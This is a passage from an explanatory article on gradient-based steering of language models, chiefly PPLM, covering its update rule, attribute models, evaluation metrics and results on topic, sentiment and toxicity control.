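# Gradient-based steering of language models: how it works and why outputs still violate specifications

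## What does it mean to steer a language model with gradients?

Gradient-based steering methods change what a pretrained language model writes without retraining it. The user adds a second, usually much smaller model that scores text for a property such as positive sentiment, a given topic or the absence of insults. Because the scorer is differentiable, the method can use the score's gradient to find small changes to the language model's internal state, or to a draft of the text, that would raise the score. It makes those changes during generation. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model using sentiment classifiers with about a thousand parameters and topic scorers that were just word lists. Their method, PPLM, became a standard baseline for later work.

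Steering moves text toward the property on average, but individual outputs often lack it. This is partly due to the goal of steering itself, so some outputs would lack the property even without any approximation.

### Tokens, activations and gradients

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which gives a probability for each possible next token. The model draws one, appends it and starts again. Working from left to right like this, with each token conditioned on those before it, makes a model autoregressive, and its probability for a whole text x of n tokens is a product:

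$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A language model turns tokens into logits through a series of vectors of real numbers. An embedding is the vector that represents one token at the model's input. Each layer of the network transforms these vectors into new ones, called hidden activations, which carry information about the context. Gradients require values that can change by any small amount, so they can be computed for these vectors but not for the tokens themselves, since no token lies halfway between "dry" and "delicious".

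A gradient is a list of slopes. For example, the gradient of a classifier's "positive" score with respect to a model's activations gives how fast the score would rise or fall if each activation were increased slightly on its own. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes all the slopes in one backward pass. Training uses these slopes to change the weights, while steering uses them to change the activations or the text and keeps the weights fixed. Because the slopes are accurate only near the current point, steering methods take small steps and recompute them.

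### The target distribution

Write a for the attribute, such as positive sentiment. The base model supplies p(x), the probability of a text, and the attribute model supplies p(a|x), the probability that text x has the attribute. Steering aims at p(x|a), the distribution of texts given that they have it. Bayes' rule connects the three:

$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

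The denominator is the same for every text, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to one. The first factor favours text that is probable under the base model, and the second favours text with the attribute.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the text so far is "The chicken was" and the model must finish the sentence with one of three words.

| Next word | Base model p(x) | Attribute model p(a\|x) | Product | Posterior p(x\|a) |
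|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| dry | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| raw | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.29, gives the last column. The probability of "delicious" has tripled, but "dry" and "raw" still total 38 per cent, so even a sampler that matches this target distribution exactly will pick one of these low-scoring words that often. This happens because the base model gave both words substantial probability and the attribute model gave them low but nonzero scores.

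Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) sharpen the result in *GeDi* by raising the attribute score to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 2, the three words above would get about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.03. The sharpened result no longer equals p(x|a). Yang and Klein (2021) note in *FUDGE* that they could strengthen their method in a similar way, but they decline to because it departs from Bayes' rule.

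The multiplication needs no gradient for three words, but it takes far more computation for real text. Krause and colleagues point out that an ordinary left-to-right classifier needs a separate pass for every candidate next token, and vocabularies typically exceed 20,000 tokens. Scoring every possible 20-token text would take some 10<sup>86</sup> evaluations. Gradient methods avoid scoring every candidate by computing a direction of improvement.

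In the toy case, we can write that direction down. The average attribute score under the base model's probabilities is 0.29. The slopes of its logarithm with respect to the three logits are 0.42 for "delicious", −0.09 for "dry" and −0.33 for "raw". Each slope equals that word's posterior probability minus its base probability. A step of size 1 along these slopes raises "delicious" from 0.20 to 0.32 and lowers "raw" from 0.50 to 0.38. Further steps to increase the average score alone would push "delicious" past its posterior probability and toward 1, because the score is highest when "delicious" has all the probability. Steering therefore also needs a restraint that keeps the text near p(x). Dathathri and colleagues found that without one, the output soon turns into unrealistic text that merely fools the classifier.

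Bayes' rule also works one token at a time:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,p(a \mid x_{\le i})$$

Here x<sub>&lt;i</sub> means the tokens before position i. Yang and Klein stress that the last factor must be the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute. In one of their poetry examples, the system needed a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. It could have written "clear" after the seventh syllable, but it wrote "pretty" first, so "clear" fell on the tenth.

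### Attributes and specifications

An attribute, such as positive sentiment, is a matter of degree, while a specification is either met or not, such as the requirement that a JSON file parse or that a sentence contain a given word. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) draws this distinction when it contrasts a classifier's score with constraint satisfaction, which is binary. Other papers, including *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022), use the terms soft and hard constraints.

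This difference affects whether the posterior allows violations. If the specification is "the sentence must contain the word *delicious*", the attribute column in the table becomes 1, 0, 0, and so does the posterior. A perfect sampler would then never break the specification. But a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so a gradient method needs a smooth substitute. This can be a trained classifier's score or, as in Kim and colleagues' method, the calculated probability that the model's current guess at the text will decode to something valid. With a classifier's score, the posterior again gives violations some probability.

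A threshold on a score also gives a yes-or-no condition. Kumar and colleagues, for example, require a toxicity classifier's output to stay below 0.01. A toxic text can still meet that condition, because the condition applies only to the classifier's output.

### Two senses of "non-autoregressive"

Kumar and colleagues call their sampler, MuCoLa, non-autoregressive because it starts with a full-length sequence of random token embeddings and revises all positions together, taking noisy gradient steps on a single score that combines fluency with the constraints. The term applies only to this decoding procedure. MuCoLa measures fluency with larger versions of GPT-2, which are autoregressive and compute it as the left-to-right product given above.

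A diffusion language model is inherently non-autoregressive. It is trained to turn noise into text, and at each of many steps it denoises the whole sequence jointly, as Kim and colleagues describe, rather than predicting each token from the tokens before it.

This determines which models one can steer. MuCoLa's kind of revision works on existing left-to-right models whose weights are available, whereas diffusion guidance needs a diffusion model. Some methods combine parallel changes with left-to-right generation. In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) use gradients to propose changes at all positions in parallel, then have the language model rewrite the response from left to right with a bias toward those proposals. They include the second step because they consider left-to-right generation best for fluency.

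### Other ways to steer

Prompting puts the request into the model's input as text. Fine-tuning continues training on text with the desired attribute, which changes the weights and usually takes a new run for each attribute. A fixed steering vector is a direction computed in advance and added to the hidden activations during generation, whereas a gradient method recomputes its direction for the current text. According to *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026), a conceptual paper on deployed systems, preference training alters weights and a hidden prompt uses up context, while intervening on activations does neither.

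Probability reweighting is the method most similar to gradient-based steering. It pursues the same Bayesian goal, or a similar one, without using gradients at generation time. GeDi runs a small language model twice, once conditioned on the wanted attribute and once on its opposite, and uses Bayes' rule to turn the two predictions into an attribute probability for every candidate token. FUDGE trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the completed text will have the attribute, then multiplies the base model's probabilities for the 200 most likely next tokens by the classifier's predictions. DExperts (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) takes the logits of an "expert" model fine-tuned on wanted text, subtracts those of an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on unwanted text, and adds the difference to the base model's logits.

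These three methods need only the base model's output probabilities, so Liu and colleagues could steer a version of GPT-3 through an interface that exposed the top 100 tokens at each step. PPLM could not have worked through that interface because backpropagation needs access to the model's internals. Reweighting does not guarantee the desired attribute either. Yang and Klein say that FUDGE cannot ensure it in every output, because its classifier is approximate and it ignores tokens outside the top 200.

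### How researchers measure the result

The natural measure for a specification is the satisfaction rate, the share of generated texts that meet it. Kim and colleagues also report pass@10, the share of specifications for which at least one of the first ten samples complied. This is a much looser standard, since a method that satisfies a specification 30 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 97 per cent of the time.

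A satisfaction rate also depends on the checker. Yang and Klein had systems complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets and used a rule-based program to test metre, rhyme and sentence ending. FUDGE passed 44 per cent of the time and Shakespeare's own lines 45 per cent, which they attributed to their rules being narrow.

Fluency is harder. The usual measure is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model:

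$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens of a text, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers generally treat lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text. They normally compute it with a model other than the one that generated the text, but different papers use different models (Dathathri and colleagues used the original GPT, Liu and colleagues GPT-2 XL, Kim and colleagues Llama 3.1), so their figures are not directly comparable.

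Perplexity can mislead whether it is high or low. Shakespeare's couplet endings scored about 334 in Yang and Klein's test, against 44 for plain GPT-2, because the judging model was trained on modern English. Repetitive text made up of common words can score low. In a toxicity test, Kumar and colleagues report a perplexity of 13 for FUDGE against 25 for unsteered GPT-2, but they don't count this as an improvement because they rank methods by closeness to the unsteered value. Human readers also sometimes notice damage that doesn't show up in perplexity. When Dathathri and colleagues steered sentiment without picking the best of several samples, perplexity stayed at about 42 while the human fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale.

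Two further measures cover some of these gaps. One is the distinct-n score, which measures variety in n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) divides the number of different n-grams by the total number of generated words. The text "the soup was good the soup was good" has eight words and four different ones, so its distinct-1 score is 0.5. In the toxicity test, FUDGE had low perplexity but a distinct-1 score of 0.47, against 0.58 for unsteered GPT-2, which fits the suspicion that its text was repetitive.

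CoLA grammaticality scores come from a classifier trained on CoLA, a corpus of acceptability judgements that *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) introduced. Pynadath and Zhang average the classifier's probability that a text is grammatical, while Kumar and colleagues report the share of texts it accepts. Both numbers are called CoLA, but they are not interchangeable.

Researchers usually check for attributes such as sentiment with a second, external classifier. The internal classifier supplies the gradient for steering, while the external one only scores the result. A high internal score is weak evidence that the text has the attribute, because the method steers the text to raise that score. Pynadath and Zhang report both scores. BOLT, an earlier gradient method, averaged 0.90 for positive sentiment on the internal classifier and 0.75 on an external one trained on Yelp reviews.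 Pynadath and Zhang's own method averaged 0.99 and 0.89.

An external classifier that shares training data with the steering classifier is not an independent check, because it will tend to make the same errors. Kumar and colleagues trained one steering classifier on movie reviews and another on Yelp reviews, then evaluated the outputs with an external classifier from each source. When they steered with the movie-review classifier, the external movie-review classifier labelled 84.6 per cent of the outputs positive, while the external Yelp classifier labelled 77.5 per cent positive.

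## How does PPLM push text toward an attribute, one token at a time?

Before GPT-2 produces each token, PPLM scores the likely continuation with the attribute model. It then backpropagates that score to the vectors GPT-2 has stored for the earlier text and uses the gradient to shift them slightly. GPT-2 predicts again from the shifted vectors, and the next token comes from this second prediction. The words already written do not change. Dathathri and colleagues suggest thinking of the shifts as gradual reinterpretations of the past.

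### The stored history

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network in which each layer lets a token draw information from the tokens before it. Every layer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. For each later token, the layer compares that token with the earlier keys to set a weight for each position, then uses those weights to sum the values. The keys and values of old tokens normally stay the same as the text grows, so standard implementations cache them instead of recomputing them at every step.

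PPLM's notation for this cache is H<sub>t</sub>, the history at time t. For a model with l layers it consists of l pairs of keys and values, covering every position so far:

$$H_t = \left[(K_t^{(1)}, V_t^{(1)}), \dots, (K_t^{(l)}, V_t^{(l)})\right]$$

One step of ordinary generation is then

$$o_{t+1},\, H_{t+1} = \mathrm{LM}(x_t, H_t), \qquad p_{t+1} = \mathrm{softmax}(W o_{t+1})$$

where x<sub>t</sub> is the most recent token, o<sub>t+1</sub> is the hidden vector that comes out of the last layer, and the matrix W turns that vector into logits.

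With the weights fixed and the last token given, the earlier text affects what comes next only through the cache H<sub>t</sub>, which is why PPLM changes H<sub>t</sub> and leaves the other activations alone. The cache is also large, so there are many directions in which the gradient can change it. In the 24-layer version of GPT-2 that PPLM steers, which uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, each token adds about 49,000 values to the cache.

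The shifts accumulate. In a publicly posted copy of *run pplm*, Uber AI's script for the method, each step starts from the history produced by the previous step, including its shifts. A push toward positive sentiment at the third word therefore still has some effect at the thirtieth.

### The update rule

For each new token, PPLM starts with a shift ΔH<sub>t</sub> of zero and builds it up in several small steps:

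$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert^{\gamma}}, \qquad g = \nabla_{\Delta H_t} \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)$$

The gradient g points in the direction that raises the log-probability of the attribute fastest, and PPLM computes its length, ‖g‖, separately for each layer. The step size α sets the strength of the steering, and α = 0 gives the original GPT-2. The exponent γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the length of the step. With γ = 1, the setting for classifiers, dividing by ‖g‖ leaves only the direction, so every step has length α regardless of how steep the log-probability is.

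Word lists need a different treatment, because a passage about space should mention a planet or an orbit now and then but not at every position. Steps of equal length would push as hard where no listed word fits as where one fits naturally. For word lists, PPLM therefore divides by the largest gradient length so far in the passage instead of the current one. A gradient one fifth as long as that maximum then gives a step one fifth as long as the maximum would. Dathathri and colleagues also found that word-list steering reads better when it changes only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, while classifier steering changes the whole history. (The posted script seems to do something else when this window is on: its mask selects the first five positions of the history, not the last five.)

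After each step PPLM recomputes the gradient from the new position. It takes 3 steps per token for word lists and 10 for classifiers. Then GPT-2 processes the most recent token again, this time with the shifted history:

$$\tilde{o}_{t+1},\, H_{t+1} = \mathrm{LM}(x_t, H_t + \Delta H_t), \qquad \tilde{p}_{t+1} = \mathrm{softmax}(W \tilde{o}_{t+1})$$

The result is a modified distribution over the vocabulary. PPLM corrects this distribution for fluency, draws the next token from the ten most probable ones, and repeats the procedure.

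The main settings are the step size α and the number of steps, and both can be set too high. At the usual α of 0.01, the prefix "The potato" with a science word list gave a passage on health research. At 0.05, the text broke down into the word "experiment" repeated. As one remedy, Dathathri and colleagues tried stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens. At a step size of 0.03, with the other settings unchanged, this turned a passage that had collapsed into repetition into a more or less readable one. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a conversational model trained on 147 million Reddit dialogues, and saw the same pattern. Replies lost their fluency once step size and step count both passed a threshold, and the range of workable settings was narrower for negative replies than for positive ones.

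PPLM's update is inspired by Metropolis-adjusted Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to repeated gradient steps and rejects some of the steps so that the results follow a chosen distribution. PPLM leaves out both the noise and the rejection test, so its only randomness comes from sampling each token. It is designed to sample from p(x|a), but its outputs aren't guaranteed to occur with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule.

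### A word list as the attribute model

The simplest attribute model is a list of words about a topic, or bag of words, and it needs no training at all. The list for "space" has eighteen entries, among them *planet*, *orbit*, *moon* and *asteroid*. The score is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to the listed words as the next token:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{i} p_{t+1}[w_i]$$

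Suppose GPT-2 gives *space* a probability of 0.015, *orbit* 0.004 and *galaxy* 0.001, and almost nothing to the other listed words. As in the previous section's toy example, the slope of the score with respect to each logit is the word's posterior probability minus its base probability. A listed word's posterior is its share of the list's total probability, 0.02, so the slopes are about 0.74 for *space*, 0.20 for *orbit* and 0.05 for *galaxy*. Every unlisted word gets a slope slightly below zero. Backpropagation then uses these slopes to compute gradients for the cached keys and values.

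The push on a listed word is thus proportional to the probability it already has. This is mostly sensible because it favours words that suit the context, but it also favours ordinary words with several meanings over distinctive ones. In one of Dathathri and colleagues' samples, the prefix "The pizza" and the space list produced text about a restaurant with plenty of seating space. ICLR Blog Track's *PPLM Revisited* (2022) proposes giving the listed words different weights to counter this focus on common English words. The posted script also drops every listed word that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into more than one token, so part of a user's list may have no effect.

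An older method called weighted decoding makes listed words more frequent by raising their probabilities directly, which is simpler than changing the history. But changing the history also affects related words that nobody listed, because the keys and values carry information about what the text is about. A shift that makes *laws* and *theory* more probable tends to make these related words more probable too. In a sample steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word did. Weighted decoding has no mechanism for this, since it leaves the model's representation of the text unchanged.

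### A classifier as the attribute model

Sentiment is hard to reduce to a list of words, so PPLM uses a trained classifier, or discriminator. The classifier averages the final-layer hidden vectors that GPT-2 computes for each token, then applies a single layer of weights. Each class has 1,024 weights and one constant, or 1,025 parameters (Madotto, Molino and Liu, 2019, *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models*). Dathathri and colleagues trained the classifier on SST-5, a set of movie-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, without changing GPT-2's weights. The classifier can be this small because GPT-2's hidden vectors contain most of the relevant information.

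A word list is easier to steer with than a classifier because the word-list score depends directly on the next-token probabilities, which change smoothly with the history. A classifier scores text, and the next token is not yet part of the text, so PPLM has to work out how a change in the history would affect the classifier's score for a sentence one token longer.

Drawing a token, appending it and running the classifier would block the gradient at the draw. In the "The chicken was" example, the probabilities are 0.2 for "delicious", 0.3 for "dry" and 0.5 for "raw". If the draw gives "raw", a very small shift in the history might raise "delicious" to 0.201, but the same random draw would almost always still give "raw", and the classifier's score would not change. In the rare cases where the shift changes the token, the score jumps. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined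 at the jumps, so backpropagation has no useful gradient to work with.

PPLM avoids the draw by using a blend of all the candidate tokens. It multiplies each token's embedding E<sub>v</sub> by the token's modified probability and adds up the results:

$$\bar{e} = \sum_{v} \tilde{p}_{t+1}(v)\, E_v$$

In the example, ē is 20 per cent "delicious", 30 per cent "dry" and 50 per cent "raw". GPT-2 processes this vector as though it were the embedding of a real token, and the classifier includes the resulting hidden vector in its average. A small rise in the probability of "delicious" slightly changes ē, which changes the hidden vector and then the score, so backpropagation can trace the gradient from the score back to the history. The posted script treats the hidden vectors of all earlier tokens as constants, which makes this the only path for the classifier's gradient. A shift in the history can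 therefore raise the score only by changing which token is likely to come next.

This estimate is biased because the score of an average embedding generally differs from the average of the individual tokens' scores. For example, suppose two equally likely tokens have the single numbers +1 and −1 as embeddings, and the network squares its input. Each token gives an output of 1, so the true average is 1, but the blended embedding is 0 and gives an output of 0. The bias is small when one token has nearly all the probability, because the blend is then close to that token's embedding, but it can be large when the model is undecided. Dathathri and colleagues name two unbiased or less biased alternatives, REINFORCE and the Gumbel-softmax trick, but they used neither, arguing that both would slow convergence.

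The blend shifts the whole distribution toward tokens that score well on average. Pushed to the limit, the objective would amount to searching for the single best next token. PPLM avoids this because always taking the token with the highest classifier score would make the text less varied and could make it degenerate.

The classifier averages over the whole text, so each new token affects its score less as the text gets longer. In a 100-token passage, the next token contributes about one hundredth of the average. The normalisation in the update rule compensates for this, because with γ = 1 a smaller gradient still produces a step of length α. PPLM therefore pushes about as hard late in a passage as early on, even where a single token can barely change the score. It also looks only one token ahead, so the classifier always scores an unfinished text.

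### Keeping the text close to the base model

Without a restraint, steering toward a high positivity score would favor strings such as "great great great great great", an example from Madotto, Molino and Liu. PPLM has two safeguards against this. Both use GPT-2's unsteered distribution, p<sub>t+1</sub>, as a reference, but one acts on the history and the other on the final probabilities.

The first safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

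$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{p}\,\|\,p) = \sum_{v} \tilde{p}(v) \log \frac{\tilde{p}(v)}{p(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the unmodified probabilities of three tokens are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the modified ones are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the divergence is about 0.42. The third token, whose probability has quadrupled, contributes the most. PPLM multiplies the divergence by 0.01 and subtracts it from the attribute score before taking the gradient, so each update balances raising the attribute score against staying close to the unmodified distribution.

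A penalty weight of 0.01 is very light. Suppose the listed words start with a total probability of 0.02, and suppose (unrealistically) that the updates could reach any next-token distribution and ran until they found the best compromise. With a penalty weight of 1, the updates would stop when the listed words had about 32 per cent of the probability. With 0.01, they would continue until the listed words had practically all of it. In real use PPLM never gets that far, but this must be largely because it takes only a few short steps, not because of the penalty. This is consistent with the "experiment" passage, which a fivefold increase in step size was enough to produce.

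The second safeguard, geometric-mean fusion, works on the output. Instead of sampling from the modified distribution, PPLM multiplies it by the unmodified one, with an exponent on each:

$$p_{\text{final}}(v) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\tilde{p}(v)^{\gamma_{gm}}\; p(v)^{1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

Here β rescales the results to add up to one, and γ<sub>gm</sub> sets how much the modified model counts relative to the original, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). Values between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well in practice. With a γ<sub>gm</sub> of 0.9, the arithmetic for the three tokens above is:

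| Token | Unmodified p | Modified p̃ | p̃<sup>0.9</sup> × p<sup>0.1</sup> | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.327 | 0.339 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.299 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.348 | 0.362 |

The final distribution stays close to the modified one. Token A regains about four of the forty percentage points it lost, and C, which the steering favoured, remains the most probable. Fusion has a stronger effect on tokens with a very low probability under the base model. If steering raised a token from one in a million to 0.4, the exponents would cut its weight to about 0.11 before rescaling, or to about 0.03 with a γ<sub>gm</sub> of 0.8. Fusion would rule out a token only if its base probability were exactly zero, which a softmax never gives.

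### Choosing among several samples

PPLM can also generate several passages for the same prompt, typically ten, and keep the one that the attribute model ranks best. The ranking uses the same score as the steering but no gradient, and it could be applied to passages from plain GPT-2 too.

Ranking can only choose from the samples it is given. If one passage in twenty has the attribute, a batch of ten contains at least one about 40 per cent of the time. If steering raises the rate to three in ten, a batch almost always contains one, as in the pass@10 example. Steering and ranking therefore reinforce each other, and a good PPLM result may come as much from selection as from the gradient. In the sentiment tests, ranking unsteered samples did about as well as steering without ranking, and combining steering and ranking did much better than either.

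PPLM uses a separate filter for repetition. It averages each passage's distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 scores and discards the passage if the average falls below a threshold, 0.85 for most topics and 0.9 for sentiment. "Great great great great great" has one distinct run of each length among five words, so its average is 0.2 and it would be discarded. The filter ignores the attribute and is meant to remove passages that are ruined by repetition but that the attribute model would rank near the top, such as a long string of listed words.

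### What the steering costs

Ordinary generation with a cache needs one forward pass through the model per token. PPLM needs many more, according to the posted script. It makes one pass over the whole text with the unmodified model to get the reference distribution for the KL penalty and the fusion. Each gradient step then takes one forward pass for a word list or two for a classifier (the second processes the blended embedding), and then one backward pass. A last forward pass gives the modified distribution. The table combines these counts with the settings that Dathathri and colleagues report. They used the toxicity classifier to steer away from insults and slurs.

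| | Word list | Sentiment classifier | Toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps per token | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exponent γ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fusion weight γ<sub>gm</sub> | 0.9 (religion: 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Samples per batch | 10, best 3 kept | 10, best 1 kept | 1 |
| Forward passes per token | 5 | 22 | 22 |
| Backward passes per token | 3 | 10 | 10 |

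These counts are for a single sample. When PPLM generates ten samples and keeps one, each token of the final sentiment-steered text takes 220 forward and 100 backward passes. The pass with the unmodified model also gets slower as the text grows, because the script has overwritten the original cache with the shifted one and has to process the text from the beginning each time.

Madotto and colleagues measured PPLM's speed in a chatbot. On a single Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card, PPLM took 148.5 seconds per token, compared with 0.123 seconds for an alternative that needs no gradients during the conversation. At those speeds, a 20-token reply would take about 50 minutes with PPLM and two and a half seconds with the alternative.

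The number of passes explains only part of this gap. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one, the classifier version should be some 40 times slower than ordinary generation, not 1,200 times. Implementation probably accounts for some of the rest, since Uber AI's script copies every gradient out of the graphics card's memory and back at each step. The timing may also include all ten candidate replies that Madotto and colleagues sampled per turn, though they sampled ten for the faster method as well. The exact ratio is therefore a poor guide to how fast a careful implementation could be, but even a 40-fold slowdown would be hard to accept in a live conversation. In his doctoral thesis, *Taming the Beast*, Madotto (2021) considers the slowdown acceptable for stories and other text that a system can generate offline, but a serious problem for dialogue.

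For a faster alternative, Madotto and colleagues ran PPLM in advance to generate replies with a given attribute, then used these replies to train adapters, small modules that sit on top of each layer of the frozen model and add less than 1.5 per cent to its parameters. The adapters' replies had the attribute more often than the PPLM replies used to train them (70 per cent against 50, according to external classifiers), but their wording was less varied. Each new attribute also requires another round of slow generation and training, whereas PPLM itself needs only a new word list or a new small classifier.

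## How well does PPLM-style steering work, from GPT-2 to current models?

PPLM used gradient updates and ranking together to get about half of GPT-2's passages on the requested topic and nearly three quarters to express the requested sentiment. Those were good results for 2019, when the main alternatives were to retrain the model or reweight its word probabilities. Developers have since trained models to follow written instructions, and on these models a one-sentence request usually works better than the steering methods researchers have compared with it.

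### The original experiments

To measure what each part of PPLM contributes, Dathathri and colleagues generated passages with plain GPT-2, with ranking only, with gradient updates only, and with both. For topics, they generated 420 passages per variant, three for each combination of seven word lists and 20 neutral openings such as "In summary". Nine paid annotators compared passages in pairs without knowing which method had produced them, and could answer that both or neither fitted the topic. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority answer was used. The sentiment test was smaller, with 90 passages per variant, half meant to be positive and half negative.

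| | Plain GPT-2 | Ranking only | Gradients only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Topic:** on topic, human judges | 11.1% | 15.8% | 46.9% | 51.7% |
| Perplexity | 39.85 | 38.39 | 43.62 | 44.04 |
| Human fluency (1–5) | 3.60 | 3.68 | 3.39 | 3.52 |
| **Sentiment:** correct, human judges | 19.3% | 41.5% | 39.6% | 73.7% |
| Correct, external classifier | 52.2% | 62.2% | 64.4% | 78.8% |
| Perplexity | 42.1 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
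| Human fluency (1–5) | 3.54 | 3.65 | 2.79 | 3.29 |

(The paper's text swaps the first two topic figures, but its per-topic results agree with the order given here.)

For topics, nearly all of the improvement comes from the gradient. Ranking adds little, partly because the word-list score identifies on-topic passages poorly. Ten unsteered passages contain 1.1 on-topic ones on average, so if a perfect ranking kept the best three, about 36 per cent of those kept would be on topic. With PPLM's ranking, 15.8 per cent were. The sentiment classifier ranked passages more accurately. Only 3.7 per cent of plain GPT-2's passages were positive, so a batch of ten would contain a positive one about 31 per cent of the time, and ranking alone selected one 28 per cent of the time.

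The sentiment averages combine two very different results. Gradients alone raised the share of positive passages from 3.7 to 41.5 per cent, but raised the share of negative ones only from 34.8 to 37.8 per cent, which is one or two passages out of 45. The share for a third attribute, clickbait, fell slightly, from 36.3 to 33.3 per cent. Yet gradients with ranking beat ranking alone on all three attributes, by 12 to 47 percentage points. Perhaps the updates produce both strong examples and ruined ones, and the ranking and repetition filter keep the strong ones. The 73.7 per cent figure is for the whole procedure, and a user who takes the first steered sample should expect about a 40 per cent chance of getting the intended sentiment.

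The external classifier shows a smaller gain than the human judges because it had to label every passage positive or negative, so plain GPT-2 scored about 50 per cent for text that readers often considered neither. The human percentages also depend on the set-up. When annotators compared full PPLM with weighted decoding, they judged that PPLM achieved the target sentiment in 61.1 per cent of passages instead of 73.7, and the target topic in 47.8 per cent instead of 51.7. A difference of a few points between methods therefore means little.

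Dathathri and colleagues also compared PPLM with CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with built-in codes for about 50 kinds of text. PPLM scored 56 per cent against CTRL's 50 on the five topics that CTRL had codes for, and 70 against 76.7 on sentiment. PPLM thus roughly matched a model trained for the purpose, using only a word list or a tiny classifier attached to a much smaller model. Weighted decoding, which here made each listed word eleven times as probable, scored 35.7 per cent on topics, though it beat full PPLM on two of the seven, legal (63.3 per cent against 40.6) and military (33.3 against 27.2).

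PPLM's own scores ranged from 27.2 per cent to 69.4 per cent, the latter for politics. *Plug and Play Language Models* names computers and space as the difficult topics, but full PPLM scored 64.4 per cent on computers, its second-best result. The claim may be based on two scores in the full results for steering with gradients alone, 4.7 per cent for space and 5.8 per cent for computers. These are probably misprints, because the two scores would have to add up to about 100 for the reported average of 46.9 per cent to be correct.

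### Why perplexity missed the damage

In the sentiment test, steering with gradients alone lowered human fluency ratings by three quarters of a point but barely changed perplexity, so anyone who looked only at perplexity would have concluded that steering didn't make the text worse.

Perplexity measures how predictable each word is from the words before it, so it is sensitive to odd word choices but much less so to a passage that makes no sense as a whole. After two words of praise for a dish, a third is easy to predict. In one sample steered toward politics, a description of a lakeside house in Toronto turns into a string of phrases about property, tax and assessed value. Each repetition is easier for a language model to predict than the last, even though a reader would give up on the passage.

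In the same experiments, perplexity was also misleading in the opposite direction, ranking the more fluent of two systems lower. Dathathri and colleagues included a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned with human feedback to write positively. Its perplexity was 217, five times that of the gradient-steered text, but annotators rated it more fluent, at 3.16 or 3.31 (the paper's tables differ) against 2.79.

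The perplexity figures are also noisy. With a standard deviation of about 34 across passages, two averages over 90 passages would have to differ by roughly ten points to rule out chance as a likely explanation. The drop in human-rated fluency is more than four times its standard error. It is unclear from the distinct-n scores whether repetition caused that drop. The summary results show less variety after steering, with distinct-1 falling from 0.37 to 0.33, but the separate results for each sentiment show more, at 0.45.

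### Steering away from toxic text

To reduce toxicity, PPLM moves against the gradient of a toxicity classifier. Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on a public set of toxic comments and generated 50 passages per prompt, without ranking them. Four volunteers labelled each passage as toxic or not.

| Prompt | Plain GPT-2 | PPLM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0.23 |
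| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.36 |
| Ten adversarial triggers | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) | below 10<sup>−85</sup> |

The adversarial triggers are nonsensical strings that an earlier attack had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. PPLM was very effective against them. With PPLM, even the worst trigger led to toxic text only 12 per cent of the time. There is only weak evidence for the paper's claim that PPLM also works well on natural prompts. None of the three changes in toxicity rate is statistically significant, and one is an increase of a single passage. Fifty samples per prompt are too few to show whether steering made GPT-2 more or less toxic on these prompts.

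The success with triggers may also have less to do with toxicity than it seems. An optimised trigger depends on exactly how GPT-2 processes a strange string, so any sizeable shift in the stored history might disrupt it. The experiment did not include a random shift of the same size, which would have tested this.

### The 2022 reproduction
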